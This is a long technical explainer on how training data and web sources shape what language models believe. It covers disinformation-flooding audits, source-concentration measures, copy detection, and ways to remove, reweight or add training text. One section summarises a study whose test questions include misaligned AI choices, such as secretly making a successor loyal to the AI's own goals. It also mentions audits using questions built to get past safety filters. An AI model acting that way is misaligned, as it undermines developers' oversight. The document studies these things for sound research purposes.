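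Only 21 responses (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used the link to support the false claim. All 34 answered narrow questions, 14 from NewsGuard and 20 from the researchers, and none answered questions about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful flooding would have affected answers to all three kinds of question.

They also object that NewsGuard's report used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, did not publish the full set of questions or the scoring rules, and did not separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that identified it as disinformation. NewsGuard defends its leading questions in *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*. It tests chatbots with three kinds of user in mind, including people who want to spread false claims, because it considers all of them part of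 real use.

The scoring rules probably explain only a small part of the gap between 33% and 5%. *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, summarises an earlier NewsGuard audit in which ten chatbots answered 57 questions each. They repeated a false claim outright in 152 of the 570 responses and with a disclaimer in another 29. Counting the responses with disclaimers raises the rate only from 27% to 32%. The choice of questions, the differences between the chatbots and the dates of the tests probably matter more.

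The data-void explanation fits the evidence better, but the evidence is thin. Thirteen questions is a small sample, even with each asked 32 times, and nearly all the links to Pravda sites came from a single chatbot, Copilot. The two explanations also overlap, since a campaign that publishes millions of articles will cover many subjects that nobody else has written about. Guerra and colleagues showed that one page can fill a void, so a flood isn't necessary. But they never published more than one page per void, so we can't tell from their experiment whether a hundred pages would have more effect.

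To help settle this, a researcher could save the pages behind an answer, withhold the Pravda pages one at a time, and then withhold them all together. If one page is enough to sustain the claim, more articles add little once the model has retrieved that page, although they may still make retrieval more likely. Asking the same questions with search off would show whether the model had also learned the claims in training. Alyukov and colleagues used the chatbots' ordinary web interfaces, so their results do not separate claims found through search from claims learned in training.

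The same problem arises in a more recent test, in which NewsGuard asked chatbots in Mandarin how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te. DeepSeek said more than a third of the population had signed, citing a May 2026 article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Copilot said eight million had signed, citing AmigoNews.net, which is part of a network of 13 fake news sites. Eight million is about a third of Taiwan's population, so the two articles may well repeat a single account.

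## Measure how few sources there are and how unrepresentative

After identifying the pages a belief depends on, an investigator still needs to find out how many separate sources those pages come from and whether their content matches informed opinion.

### Decide what to count

A source's share is its part of a total:

*s*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₖ)

Here *c*ᵢ is the amount attributed to source *i*, and *k* is the number of sources. The result depends heavily on what *c* counts, so anyone who publishes a share should name the quantity. Page counts measure how much of the available text comes from each source, citations measure which sites a web-searching model shows its users, and removal effects measure what the answer depends on. The enthusiast's site has 31 of the 83 pages that name the tramway, a share of 37%, but its share of the removal effects is zero because removing it didn't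 change the answer.

Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) calculated citation shares this way in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*. (This is not the Li who built FakeWiki.) They counted each site at most once per answer, so repeated links did not inflate its share. An investigator should also leave out citations that don't support the claim. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI Overview, the summary Google generates above its search results, that named Jake Paul as the winner of a boxing match that had not yet taken place. The overview cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, said that Paul had won.

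The investigator should use one removal effect for each group of copies, such as the walker's blog and the news site that copied it, because the effects of removing each copy alone don't add up to the effect of removing the whole group.

Influence scores don't convert into percentages because some are negative. Suppose three sources have total scores of 6, 5 and −9. The sum is 2, so their "shares" would be 300%, 250% and −450%. Dropping the minus sign would count text that made the answer less probable as support for it. The investigator should report the supporting total (11) and the opposing total (9) separately. Even within the supporting total, shares of 55% and 45% would be rough, because the scores are inaccurate for copies of the same text.

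### Calculate the effective number of sources

The effective number of sources is

*N* = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₖ²)

The sum in the formula is the chance that two pages, or two citations, picked at random come from the same source. *N* equals *k* when *k* sources have equal shares, so it is 1 when one source has everything.

If five websites have shares of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, the squares add up to 0.225, so the effective number of sources is 1/0.225, or 4.4. If the first three sites all copied one article, they count as a single source with a share of 0.75. The squares then add up to 0.595, and the effective number falls to 1.7. For the tramway's closing year, 23 of the 24 different texts probably go back to the record society, which gives an effective number of 1.1.

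Competition regulators use the same sum of squares, called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to judge how far a few companies control a market. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) applied it to the web traffic of news outlets in 77 countries. Britain had 215 identified owners and Türkiye only 26, but Britain had fewer effective owners (5.3 against 7.4) because the BBC received 40% of British traffic. Grouping outlets by owner instead of counting them separately raised the index by a median factor of 1.30. Newspapers with the same owner don't necessarily copy each other, though, since each may send its own reporter to the archive.

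The largest share alone gives an upper bound on the effective number of sources, since *N* cannot exceed 1/*s*₁². If one source accounts for half of the total, there are at most four effective sources, however many others share the rest. This bound is useful when a study publishes only the top share.

### Find out which sources copied

Comparing word sequences catches near-copies but misses a journalist's rewording of a website. Shared errors can reveal that kind of copying, and they also make the best trace markers. *Truth discovery*, a branch of database research, estimates which claims are true when sources conflict. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) proposes using shared errors to account for copying among those sources.

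*Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) turns this into a score. For two sources that are equally accurate, the chance that they agree on a detail independently is

*q* = *pA*² + (1 − *p*)(1 − *A*)²/*n*

where *p* is the probability that the shared detail is true, *A* is the share of details that each source gets right, and *n* is the number of equally likely wrong answers. If a copier copies any given detail with probability *r*, then the agreement is

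(1 − *r*) + *r*[*pA* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *A*)]/*q*

times as likely with copying as without it. In the paper's example, two poor sources (*A* = 0.2) share a detail that is almost certainly false (*p* = 0.01). With *n* = 50 and *r* = 0.8, the ratio is about 49.

If two tourist guides each get 80% of their details right and both call the locomotive *Little Hester*, the ratio is 23, with the other numbers unchanged. It is only 1.2 if they agree on a detail that is 99% certain to be true. If they disagree on a detail, the ratio is 0.2, because a copier would probably have copied that detail. Ratios for unrelated details multiply, so two shared errors and three disagreements give about 4.

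If the investigator thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance of copying, a shared error with a ratio of 23 raises it to about 72%. The ratio doesn't mean that copying is 23 times as likely as independence.

The calculation requires knowing which details are false, which may be what the investigator is trying to find out. *Data Fusion* (2015) gives an example with five sources, three of which share the same false values, so a majority vote would choose the errors. Truth-discovery programs deal with this by first assuming that every source is equally accurate, then estimating the copying between sources, the true values and each source's accuracy in turn, and repeating until the estimates settle. Niche subjects rarely provide enough details for this method, so checking a few by hand against original documents, such as the locomotive builder's records, is likely to work better.

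*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that the method fails when sources copy from a good source, because there are few errors to share. It also lists patterns that look like direct copying, such as two sites that both copied a third, or a chain of copies. In all of these patterns, the sites belong in one group when counting sources.

Some sites copy part of their content and research the rest. One sign of this is that a site's accuracy on the details it shares with another site differs greatly from its accuracy on everything else. Merging such a site completely with the other would ignore its own research. Some of the programs compared in *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) reduce the weight of a copier's vote instead. It is simpler to calculate the effective number of sources twice, once with the doubtful sites merged and once with them separate, and publish both figures. In the example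 of five websites, the result would be "between 1.7 and 4.4 sources".

Dates help establish who copied whom. The investigator looks for the earliest version of each page that contains the claim, using web archives and, for an encyclopedia, the public edit history. The date printed on a page may be only the date of its latest revision.

Citation chains need the same check, because they can run in a circle. Suppose somebody adds *Little Hester* to an encyclopedia article in 2012 without a source. A newspaper takes the name from the article in 2015, and in 2016 an editor adds the newspaper to the article as a reference. The name now appears in two respectable places that seem to confirm each other, and a model may learn it from both. To find such a circle, the investigator follows each page's citations until they reach evidence from outside the group, such as a company minute book or an interview.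 If the citations only lead back to where they started, the encyclopedia and the newspaper count as one source. The edit history would show that the name was in the article three years before the newspaper printed it.

### Compare the account with an outside standard

Judging whether a source is unrepresentative requires a standard that doesn't depend on that source. It is best to choose the standard before reading the model's answers, because an investigator who looks for one afterwards can usually find somebody who supports their own view.

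A specialist bibliography works well for a subject with a printed literature. The investigator takes perhaps twenty checkable statements from the main works and records whether each website agrees with them, contradicts them or leaves them out. Omissions matter as much as errors, because a history of the tramway could be accurate in every sentence and never mention a strike that all the books discuss. If there is no printed literature, several experts can rate statements separately, without knowing which came from the model.

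For a subject that people mainly write about in another language, English pages are a poor standard of comparison. Li and colleagues put the same 500 questions to Google in English and Chinese, and only 179 of the 5,341 sites cited in the AI Overviews appeared in both sets. But texts in the local language may have their own slant. Carragher found that when people asked AI systems questions in a country's own language, 16.7% of the citations to that country's outlets went to state-controlled media, compared with 6.0% for questions in English. Russia and China accounted for most of the difference.

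When experts disagree, the standard is the spread of their views. Suppose that, of ten regional historians, five blame the tramway's closure on falling slate prices, four on the landslip and one on competition from lorries. The model's sources have shares of 0, 0.95 and 0.05 for the same three explanations. Half the sum of the absolute differences measures the mismatch:

½(|0.5 − 0| + |0.4 − 0.95| + |0.1 − 0.05|) = 0.55

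The scale runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. The landslip is a respectable explanation here, so a website that supports it isn't a fringe source, but the model's answer is still misleading if it gives the landslip as the settled cause. Counting how many experts hold each view is a crude measure, however, and experts can copy one another too. If four of the historians rely on one thesis, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

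### Small-language Wikipedias

For some languages, Wikipedia is one of the few public collections of text, so one careless contributor can supply much of what a model learns. In August 2020, a Reddit user discovered that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written a huge part of the Scots edition. The articles were mostly English, spelled to suggest a Scottish accent (Rivero, 2020, *How a Scots Wikipedia scandal highlighted AI's data problem*).

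Estimates of the teenager's share vary. Rivero says it was most of the edition, while another count is nearly 23,000 articles, or about a third. A share of one third would limit the edition to at most nine effective authors, even if thousands of other people had written the rest, and a share of one half would limit it to four.

Rivero raises the possibility that some models learned their whole idea of Scots grammar and vocabulary from these articles, but showing that they did would take a removal test. The evidence that the articles are unrepresentative is much clearer. Robert McColl Millar, a professor of linguistics and Scottish language at the University of Aberdeen, judged that they showed very limited knowledge of Scots, whether modern or older.

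It matters what experts disagree about, as an earlier dispute over the same edition shows. In 2008, a Conservative politician dismissed it as a cheap attempt to create a language, while the director of the Dictionary of the Scots Language welcomed its success as a rebuke to people who run Scots down. Their remarks were about the standing of Scots and don't help to decide whether a given article uses its grammar correctly, which only people who know the language can judge.

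After the discovery, volunteers reviewed the edition and deleted most of the teenager's articles. The edition shrank from about 55,000 articles in 2018 to about 34,000 by late 2026. A model trained on an old copy could still have learned from the deleted articles.

Automatically generated articles are a more common problem than a lone enthusiast. Rivero reports that a single bot wrote almost all of the Wikipedia in Cebuano, a Philippine language with about 16 million speakers. That edition was then the second largest after English. Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, measured the repetition in every edition except English by removing text in the wrong script and then duplicate or nearly duplicate articles. This eliminated 29% of articles, including 80% of the 6.1 million in Cebuano. Removing exact duplicates alone eliminated almost 60% of the articles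 in the Yorùbá edition. Many of those duplicates contained only the word for "reference".

A small edition can still be good. Of the languages with the fewest digital resources, 113 had editions in the best of the researchers' four quality groups. Passing these filters also doesn't prove that the text is good. Many of the teenager's articles would probably have passed, because they used the right alphabet and covered different subjects.

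Machine translation is similarly hard to catch. Tatariya and colleagues, citing 2025 reporting by Judah, call it a well-documented problem that is difficult to reduce without human reviewers, especially in languages with few texts. They also cite research in which speakers of Creole languages often could not understand sentences from Wikipedias in their own languages. Developers still train models on these editions. The widely used multilingual BERT apparently learned from the unfiltered Cebuano and Vietnamese text.

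If people then use such models to translate more articles, the next models learn the earlier models' mistakes. In Rivero's article, David Yarowsky, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, compared this to an echo chamber. Developers often test models on Wikipedia too, so a model that has learned the wrong grammar may score well because the test contains the same errors.

### How concentrated AI search citations are

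Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that AI search tools rely heavily on some sites, but whether they narrow the range of sources depends on the comparison. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) put 11,000 ordinary questions to several systems. Wikipedia appeared on 81% of Google's standard results pages but in only 49% of the answers from GPT-4o-mini with web search. However, Google listed nine or ten results, while GPT-4o-mini typically cited three pages. If Wikipedia appeared at most once per list, it made up about 9% of Google's results and 16% of GPT-4o-mini's citations.

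Citations can also make an answer look more varied than it is. Huang and colleagues split the answers into single statements and estimated how well each cited page supported them. In Google's AI Overviews, Wikipedia pages supported 5.4 percentage points more of the content than the average page cited in the same answer, while social media and forum pages supported 22.1 points less. Long pages tend to score higher on this measure, which may explain part of the gap.

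Grossman and colleagues (SIGIR 2026) found that AI Overviews relied slightly less on popular sites than ordinary Google search did. The thousand most popular sites supplied 36.5% of the sources in AI Overviews, 37.8% in ordinary search and 27.9% in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The difference between AI Overviews and ordinary search was larger for the top-ranked source, which came from one of those sites for 40.0% of questions in AI Overviews and 52.7% in ordinary search.

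The AI Overview and the ordinary results for a question shared only 18% of their combined sources on average. Xu and Iqbal (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, likewise found that nearly 30% of the domains that AI Overviews cited were missing from the first page of results. An investigator therefore can't substitute an ordinary results page for the sources behind an AI answer. A single run isn't enough either, because when Grossman and colleagues ran the same search twice at the same moment, the sources in the two AI Overviews overlapped by only 66% on average.

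Carragher found that news citations were more concentrated than what people read. Across countries, the median concentration index for news citations was higher than the index for web traffic by a factor of 2.08 in Gemini, 1.57 in AI Overviews, 1.35 in ChatGPT and 1.23 in Grok. Some of this concentration is unavoidable because an answer has room for only a few sources. This doesn't contradict Grossman and colleagues, who looked at all kinds of sites and compared them with search results instead of readers' visits.

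Asking a second chatbot is weaker confirmation than it seems, because AI systems rank news outlets similarly. Carragher measured a correlation of 0.65 between their rankings. The correlation would be about 0.26 if the systems resembled one another only because they all favour outlets with many readers.

Many studies report a *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when all sources have equal shares and approaches 1 when a few have nearly everything. It measures inequality, so it is a poor guide to how few sources there are. Two sites with half of the citations each have a Gini coefficient of 0. Figures from *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) show the difficulty:

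| Models | News citations that go to the top 20 sources | Gini coefficient | Different news sources cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 67.3% | 0.83 | 707 |
| Google | 31.9% | 0.69 | 881 |
| Perplexity | 28.5% | 0.77 | 1,430 |

Perplexity's top 20 sources made up a smaller share of its citations than Google's did, but its Gini coefficient was higher, probably because it also cited many sources only once or twice.

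Baidu, the Chinese search engine, had the most concentrated citations in these studies. Li and colleagues found that one site, apparently Baidu's own encyclopedia, received 27.1% of the citations in Baidu's Chinese AI answers, compared with 5.5% to 6.6% for the top site in Google's. Baidu's effective number of sources was therefore below 14. Li and colleagues counted Baidu's encyclopedia, question-and-answer service and publishing platform as separate sites, so grouping sites by owner would lower the number further.

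None of these studies measured niche subjects separately, and an average over thousands of questions can hide an answer that rests on one page. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) give some idea of what chatbots cite beyond the popular sites. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The 25 most-cited domains received 23.8% of the citations, and 59.1% of the domains appeared only once. Of the pages a detection program could read, it classified about 16% as AI-generated, and 97.1% of those were outside the top 25 domains. The true figure may be higher, because the program missed about 31% of the articles in a test on sites known for AI-generated text. An AI-generated page may only reword another page, so an investigator who finds five obscure sites in agreement should check them for shared errors before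 counting them as five independent sources.

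## Correct the training data by removing, adding or reweighting text

If an unrepresentative site dominates a belief stored in a model's weights, the developer can remove the site's pages from the training data, give them less weight, or replace part of the data with other text before training the next version. Outsiders can do this only with an open model that they can afford to retrain.

### Removal, reweighting and replacement

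These changes can have quite different effects, so a measurement of one doesn't predict the others. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, define each effect in terms of some measurement *f* of the trained model, such as the share of its answers that give 1911 as the Penmoor Tramway's closing year:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Remove document *z* | *f*(θ without *z*) − *f*(θ) |
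| Reweight document *z* | slope of *f*(θ with weight 1 + ε on *z*) at ε = 0 |
| Replace mixture *w* with *w*′ | *f*(θ from *w*′) − *f*(θ from *w*) |

Here θ stands for the parameters after training, and a mixture is a list of how much text comes from each part of the collection. Influence scores estimate the slope, which describes the effect of a very small change in weight, so they can badly understate the effect of removing every copy of a page. The effect of replacing text also depends on what the developer uses instead. If the developer replaces the record society's pages with histories of other tramways, the model may learn to guess a typical closing year, which it would be less likely to learn from general web text.

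Attribution also measures how text influenced past training, which may differ from its effect on future training. Matlin and colleagues point out that text may add little once a model has learned what it teaches, while text that contributed nothing early on may become useful after the model has learned the necessary background. The most influential pages in the last training run are therefore not always the best ones to give more weight in the next.

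### An example with forty pages

Suppose the training text contains 40 pages on a subject, of which 30 come from one large site and the other ten come from ten small sites. The developer wants the large site to supply no more than half of what the model learns from. Counting one pass over one page as one unit of exposure, the main options are:

| Change | Large site | Small sites | Total exposure | Large site's share |
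|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 10 | 40 | 75% |
| Remove the large site | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| Weight its pages at one third | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| Use each small site's page three times | 30 | 30 | 60 | 50% |
| Weight the large site at two thirds and use the other pages twice | 20 | 20 | 40 | 50% |

The last three options all raise the effective number of sources from 1.8 to 3.6, but their total exposure ranges from 20 to 60. A model usually needs at least a few dozen documents to hold a belief firmly, so the model may not learn the subject if the large site is weighted at one third. It would stop repeating the site's mistakes, but it might guess instead.

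Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that a model can abruptly stop learning facts when the text containing them falls below a certain share of its training data. They trained models with 410 million parameters on web text mixed with biographies of 1.28 million invented people. When biographies made up 30% of the text or less, the models recalled almost none of the facts. At 40%, they recalled about 80%. Longer training barely helped below the threshold. A smaller model still recalled almost nothing after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

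The researchers' explanation is that a model has limited capacity and uses it where it reduces the loss most, so a fact that comes up too rarely isn't worth storing. Their theory predicts that the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact falls with model size *M*:

threshold frequency ∝ 1/*M*^(α + 1)

The constant α describes how quickly the loss on ordinary web text falls as models grow. In Gu and colleagues' experiments the whole exponent was about 1.15, so a model ten times as large could learn facts about 14 times as rare. A very large model might therefore learn from 20 exposures what a small one could not. They also expect the change to be less abrupt in real text, which is more varied than their biographies. No niche subject makes up 30% of the web. Their percentages don't apply to the forty pages, but halving the exposure is still risky.

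Leaving facts out can help a model learn those that remain. When Gu and colleagues kept only half of the biographies without reducing the share of training devoted to them, each remaining person came up twice as often, and accuracy rose from almost zero to 37%. In another test, they added short entries giving only a name, birth date and occupation to a set of Wikipedia biographies. Adding entries that totaled 30% of the biographies' length increased the number of facts learned about twentyfold, again with the same share of training. A developer with little room for a niche subject may do better to concentrate on its most important facts than to include every page.

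Using the ten small sites' pages three times avoids the loss of exposure, but it also repeats their errors, and exact copies teach a model less usable knowledge than varied wordings do. Equal shares may not settle a dispute either, since Krestnikov's small models mostly showed no preference between correct solutions and an equally common set of consistent errors. The small sites' pages can counter a claim only if they address it. If none of them mentions why the tramway closed, the large site is still the only source for the cause, whatever weights the developer chooses.

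### Remove a subject or a site

Removing an entire subject from the training text works well. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning biology that might help someone build a weapon. They compiled a list of specialist terms and removed every document that contained at least two of them, which was about 8% of the main collection and 9% of the text for the final training stage. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. On questions without answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance, and the researchers found no loss of general ability. The knowledge was also hard to restore with up to 10,000 steps of further training.

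But the filtered models could still answer the questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Cleaning the training text therefore doesn't stop a web-searching model from finding the same bad page and repeating it.

Filtering whole documents is imprecise, because a page about something else may contain one relevant sentence. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine from the training text while trying to keep related subjects such as biology. In one version they deleted whole documents, and in another they replaced only the medical tokens with a placeholder and skipped them when adjusting the parameters. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute, compared with about one thirtieth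 after document filtering. Token filtering also did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology for the same loss of medical knowledge.

Both experiments were meant to leave the model ignorant of a subject, but someone correcting a niche belief usually wants the model to know the subject and get it right. Removing one site is closer to that goal. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) started with a large collection of educational web pages and removed every site that had disallowed AI companies' crawlers, which cut 8% of the tokens. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the text before and after the removal. The average score on ten general tests was 42.5 with the sites, 42.8 without them, and 42.6 when they also removed 1,158 news publishers.

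Performance on specialised subjects depended more on particular publishers. After long training on the permitted text, restoring the blocked medical sites in a final stage raised scores on a biomedical test from 61.4 to 63.0 and on a set of health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. In a shorter training run, restoring the sites made almost no difference to either score.

Removing a site also leaves copies of its articles on other sites. The share of documents containing a long exact passage from a New York Times article fell only from 0.354% before the removal to 0.267% afterwards, often because other sites had republished the articles. On 1,000 factual questions drawn from the newspaper, accuracy fell from 28.9% to 27.5%, a difference that chance could easily explain. If a developer removes a site because of its errors, many of those errors will probably remain unless the developer also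 searches the training text for copies and rewordings and removes them.

### Use influence scores to choose what to remove

Deleting the documents with the highest influence scores worked poorly when Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tried it on toxic language in *IF-GUIDE*. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text, used EK-FAC to score each document's influence on toxic answers, removed the top-ranked documents, and retrained the model. Removing up to 10% of the text reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 21%, and its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by 13%.

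A simpler filter worked better. Replacing documents that a toxicity classifier flagged as suspicious with clean ones reduced average peak toxicity by 39% without raising perplexity. The comparison somewhat favors the filter, because the same classifier was also used to score the results.

Coalson and colleagues then changed the method in several ways. They subtracted each token's influence on harmless text from its influence on toxic text, since many high scores came from common words and punctuation. They looked for documents with many tokens in the top 1% of scores, and selected those tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of the whole collection. Finally, instead of deleting the selected tokens, they trained the model to make them less likely:

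*L* = −Σ ln *p*(ordinary tokens) + λ Σ ln *p*(selected tokens)

The first sum is the usual loss. The second has the opposite sign, so training lowers the probability of the selected tokens. λ sets the strength of this penalty. Average peak toxicity fell by 82% in the small model, while perplexity rose by about 4%. The side effects were worse in larger models. For Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity rose by 29%, which the researchers attribute to the small amount of training text.

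Selecting tokens worked much better than selecting documents, but part of the improvement came from the penalty. It is also unclear how well a penalty would work for facts, because toxic language is undesirable almost everywhere, whereas "1911" is the right answer to thousands of other questions. Penalizing "1911" after the tramway's name might suppress a wrong closing year, but it would not supply the right one.

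Matlin and colleagues see this experiment as an example of how attribution should guide the choice of training text. They argue that a ranking of documents is useful only for the training run it describes, while an explanation of why those documents matter can lead to a rule that works on new text. A developer would use influence scores to find a property that the harmful or helpful documents share, test whether it matters by changing the training data, then build a filter that detects it and takes little compute to run. For a niche subject, the property might be that a page repeats another site's account without adding anything.

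The paper reports no new experiments, but it states that its proposal fails if rules derived from attribution don't beat simpler methods, such as quality classifiers, on text that wasn't used to find the rules. Each method must use the same total computing power, including any used for attribution. In the suggested test, researchers would look for a rule in 10 billion tokens, use it to choose 10 billion tokens from a separate pool, and train a one-billion-parameter model on them at least three times. For competing methods, they could use the computing power saved to train on more text or try other mixtures. The proposal would fail at that scale if the attribution-based rule lost on two different abilities.

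Coalson and colleagues found and tested the tokens in the same collection, so their results don't settle the question. For niche subjects, the alternative that takes the least computation is a keyword search for the subject's name. Influence scores would be worth the extra computation only if they found much that the search missed, such as pages that use another name.

### Remove duplicates

Developers already remove many duplicates, mainly because this tends to improve models, as Chang, Park and colleagues note. According to research summarised in *Merlin* (2026), removing exact repeated passages reduces word-for-word memorisation about tenfold. *Merlin* also reports that near-copies contribute about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as exact ones, so a filter that catches only exact copies leaves much of the repetition in place.

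*SoftDedup* (2024) proposes giving duplicated text less weight instead of deleting it, so the reduction can be adjusted. It also describes programs that group pages by meaning, which could catch some rewordings. Grouping by meaning is riskier on a niche subject, because two historians who independently reach the same conclusion may look like duplicates. Deleting one of their pages would remove independent confirmation, which is already scarce on such a subject.

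For the Penmoor Tramway, ordinary deduplication would remove the mirror site's nine pages, reducing the record society's group from 44 pages to 35. The newspaper articles and tourist guides would remain because they use different words. The program might also keep the mirror and discard the original, since it isn't designed to favor the society's own address.

### Add documents

Added text can outweigh what is already in the training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether stories and articles about dangerous AI make models choose dangerous actions. They had the language model Claude Opus 4.5 generate 4,174 questions from writings on AI safety. Each question offered an AI assistant two choices, one of them misaligned, meaning that it went against what the assistant's developers or users wanted. One question asked whether the assistant would secretly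 make its successor loyal to the assistant's own goals. For 2,671 of the questions, they had other language models write thousands of documents about AI systems in similar situations.

They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. In two versions, the generated documents made up about 1% of the text. These are the shares of misaligned choices before any assistant training:

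| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples while keeping all the original text reduced misaligned choices far more than removing the existing discussion of AI. The difference remained after the later training that turned the models into assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

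The documents also worked when the researchers added them late in training. In a separate comparison of the finished assistants, the rate was 13.2% when the documents appeared throughout training and 15.2% when they appeared only in the last 1%. A developer could therefore try a correction on an existing model without repeating the whole training run.

Not every effect lasted through assistant training. Afterward, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

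The experiment measured how models choose between actions, not whether they believe a fact. A general tendency can carry over to new situations, as it did on the questions without matching documents, but a model can't work out when one tramway closed from learning when another did. The researchers also tested the assistants on PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying popularity, and each assistant answered 10% or 11% correctly. The added documents were unrelated to those questions, and scores that low leave little room to detect harm.

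The quantity of text was also enormous, averaging about 2,800 documents for each matching question, while a niche subject may have forty pages in all. Slocum and colleagues' planted claims are better evidence that added text can change factual beliefs, but their work also used tens of thousands of generated documents. Documents added to correct a false belief also have to agree on the details. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite biology papers with errors and added the results to the training text, but this worked no better than filtering alone. They suspect that changing each document separately failed to produce a coherent false account.

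### Find or commission new sources

When the existing pages are poor, the developer can look for better ones that its crawler missed. Common Crawl favours sites that many others link to, whereas *Data Scout* (2026) describes a program that searches for specialised text directly. It uses a language model to divide a subject into narrower topics, searches the web for pages on each, samples the sites it finds, and collects more pages from the promising ones. Training a model on 1.9 billion tokens gathered this way improved its school mathematics as much as training it on the same amount of text from an established mathematics collection. Mathematics is not a niche subject, but the same approach could find a local historian's website that few other sites link to.

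The best source on a niche subject may be unavailable for training because its publisher restricts AI companies' use of its site. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) revised a test of factual knowledge whose answers sometimes appear on very few websites. It dropped every question whose reference pages came from publishers with such restrictions, which reduced the test from 2,664 questions to 1,855. A developer who needs a restricted source may have to license it or train the model without it.

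If no good text exists, a developer could pay someone to write it. For example, a historian could examine the tramway company's minute book and write an account that doesn't rely on the record society. That would add a second source even if it only confirmed the society's date. Paying ten writers to summarise the society's website wouldn't add a source, because every summary would rely on the society.

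Automatic rewording has the same limitation. Developers now use it on a large scale, and *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes 486 billion tokens that a language model produced by rewriting web pages. Under the instructions reproduced in *KItCAT* (2026), the model must vary the vocabulary and style without removing, changing or adding facts, so the original's errors survive. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) describes making 49 paraphrases of each of 36 documents, or 1,764 in all. Even if each original came from a different author, the collection would have only 36 sources.

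A less strict rewording may alter the account. *AFCS* (2026) notes that the rewriting model usually determines which facts are mentioned, so it could keep the closing year and drop the author's doubts about it. *AFCS* instead extracts the facts first and assigns each one to a writing attempt. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* also has a model write background material to accompany medical and legal documents. This can help explain a difficult page, but the background comes from the writing model's own training and can include any mistakes that model has learned.

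Rewording is still useful for sources that deserve more exposure. In the forty-page example, the developer could use each of the ten small sites' pages once and add two rewordings of it, instead of using the same page three times. The large site's share would still be 50% and the total exposure would still be 60, but the model would be more likely to learn facts it could use in its answers. The developer should check the 20 rewordings against the originals before training.

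## Label training text by source

A developer can also keep every page in the training text and attach a source label to each one, such as a web address, a site name or a code. These labels might lead the model to learn more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones, even if the developer doesn't change how often the model trains on each. They might also let the model name the document or site where it learned a claim, which would save an investigator most of the search.

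### How a label could affect learning

Developers usually discard a page's address before training. If they put it in front of the page's text instead, it becomes part of the context for every prediction on that page, so the page's gradient depends on the address as well as the text. Influence scores start from the dot product of this gradient and the gradient for a question, so they depend on the address too. A large positive dot product means that a training step on the page makes the model better at answering the question. If the dot product is near zero, the model may memorise the page without being able to use it to answer the question.

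Suppose that pages with label A usually agree with the rest of the training text and pages with label B usually contradict it. Applying the claims from A's pages to other text improves the model's predictions, while applying those from B's pages makes them worse. Training might therefore produce parameters that make the dot product larger after label A. The model would then learn more from a new page with label A, even if no other text confirmed its claims.

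Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using random strings as labels. They took questions and answers about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with made-up aliases. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model in two stages. The first stage mixed the questions with statements such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", in which "qwerty" is the label and "xyz" is the alias. Statements with one label always matched the alias to the right person, and those with the other always matched it to the wrong one. The second stage contained only statements about new aliases, with no questions that could confirm or contradict them.

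The model answered questions about the new aliases better when the statements had the reliable label. The difference was small but held up over 20 repetitions. The model learned to predict both kinds of statement equally well, so the label affected how well it could use the information rather than how well it memorised it. Even before the second stage, the gradients of statements with the reliable label were closer in direction to those of the matching questions, which fits the explanation above. The researchers could not establish why.

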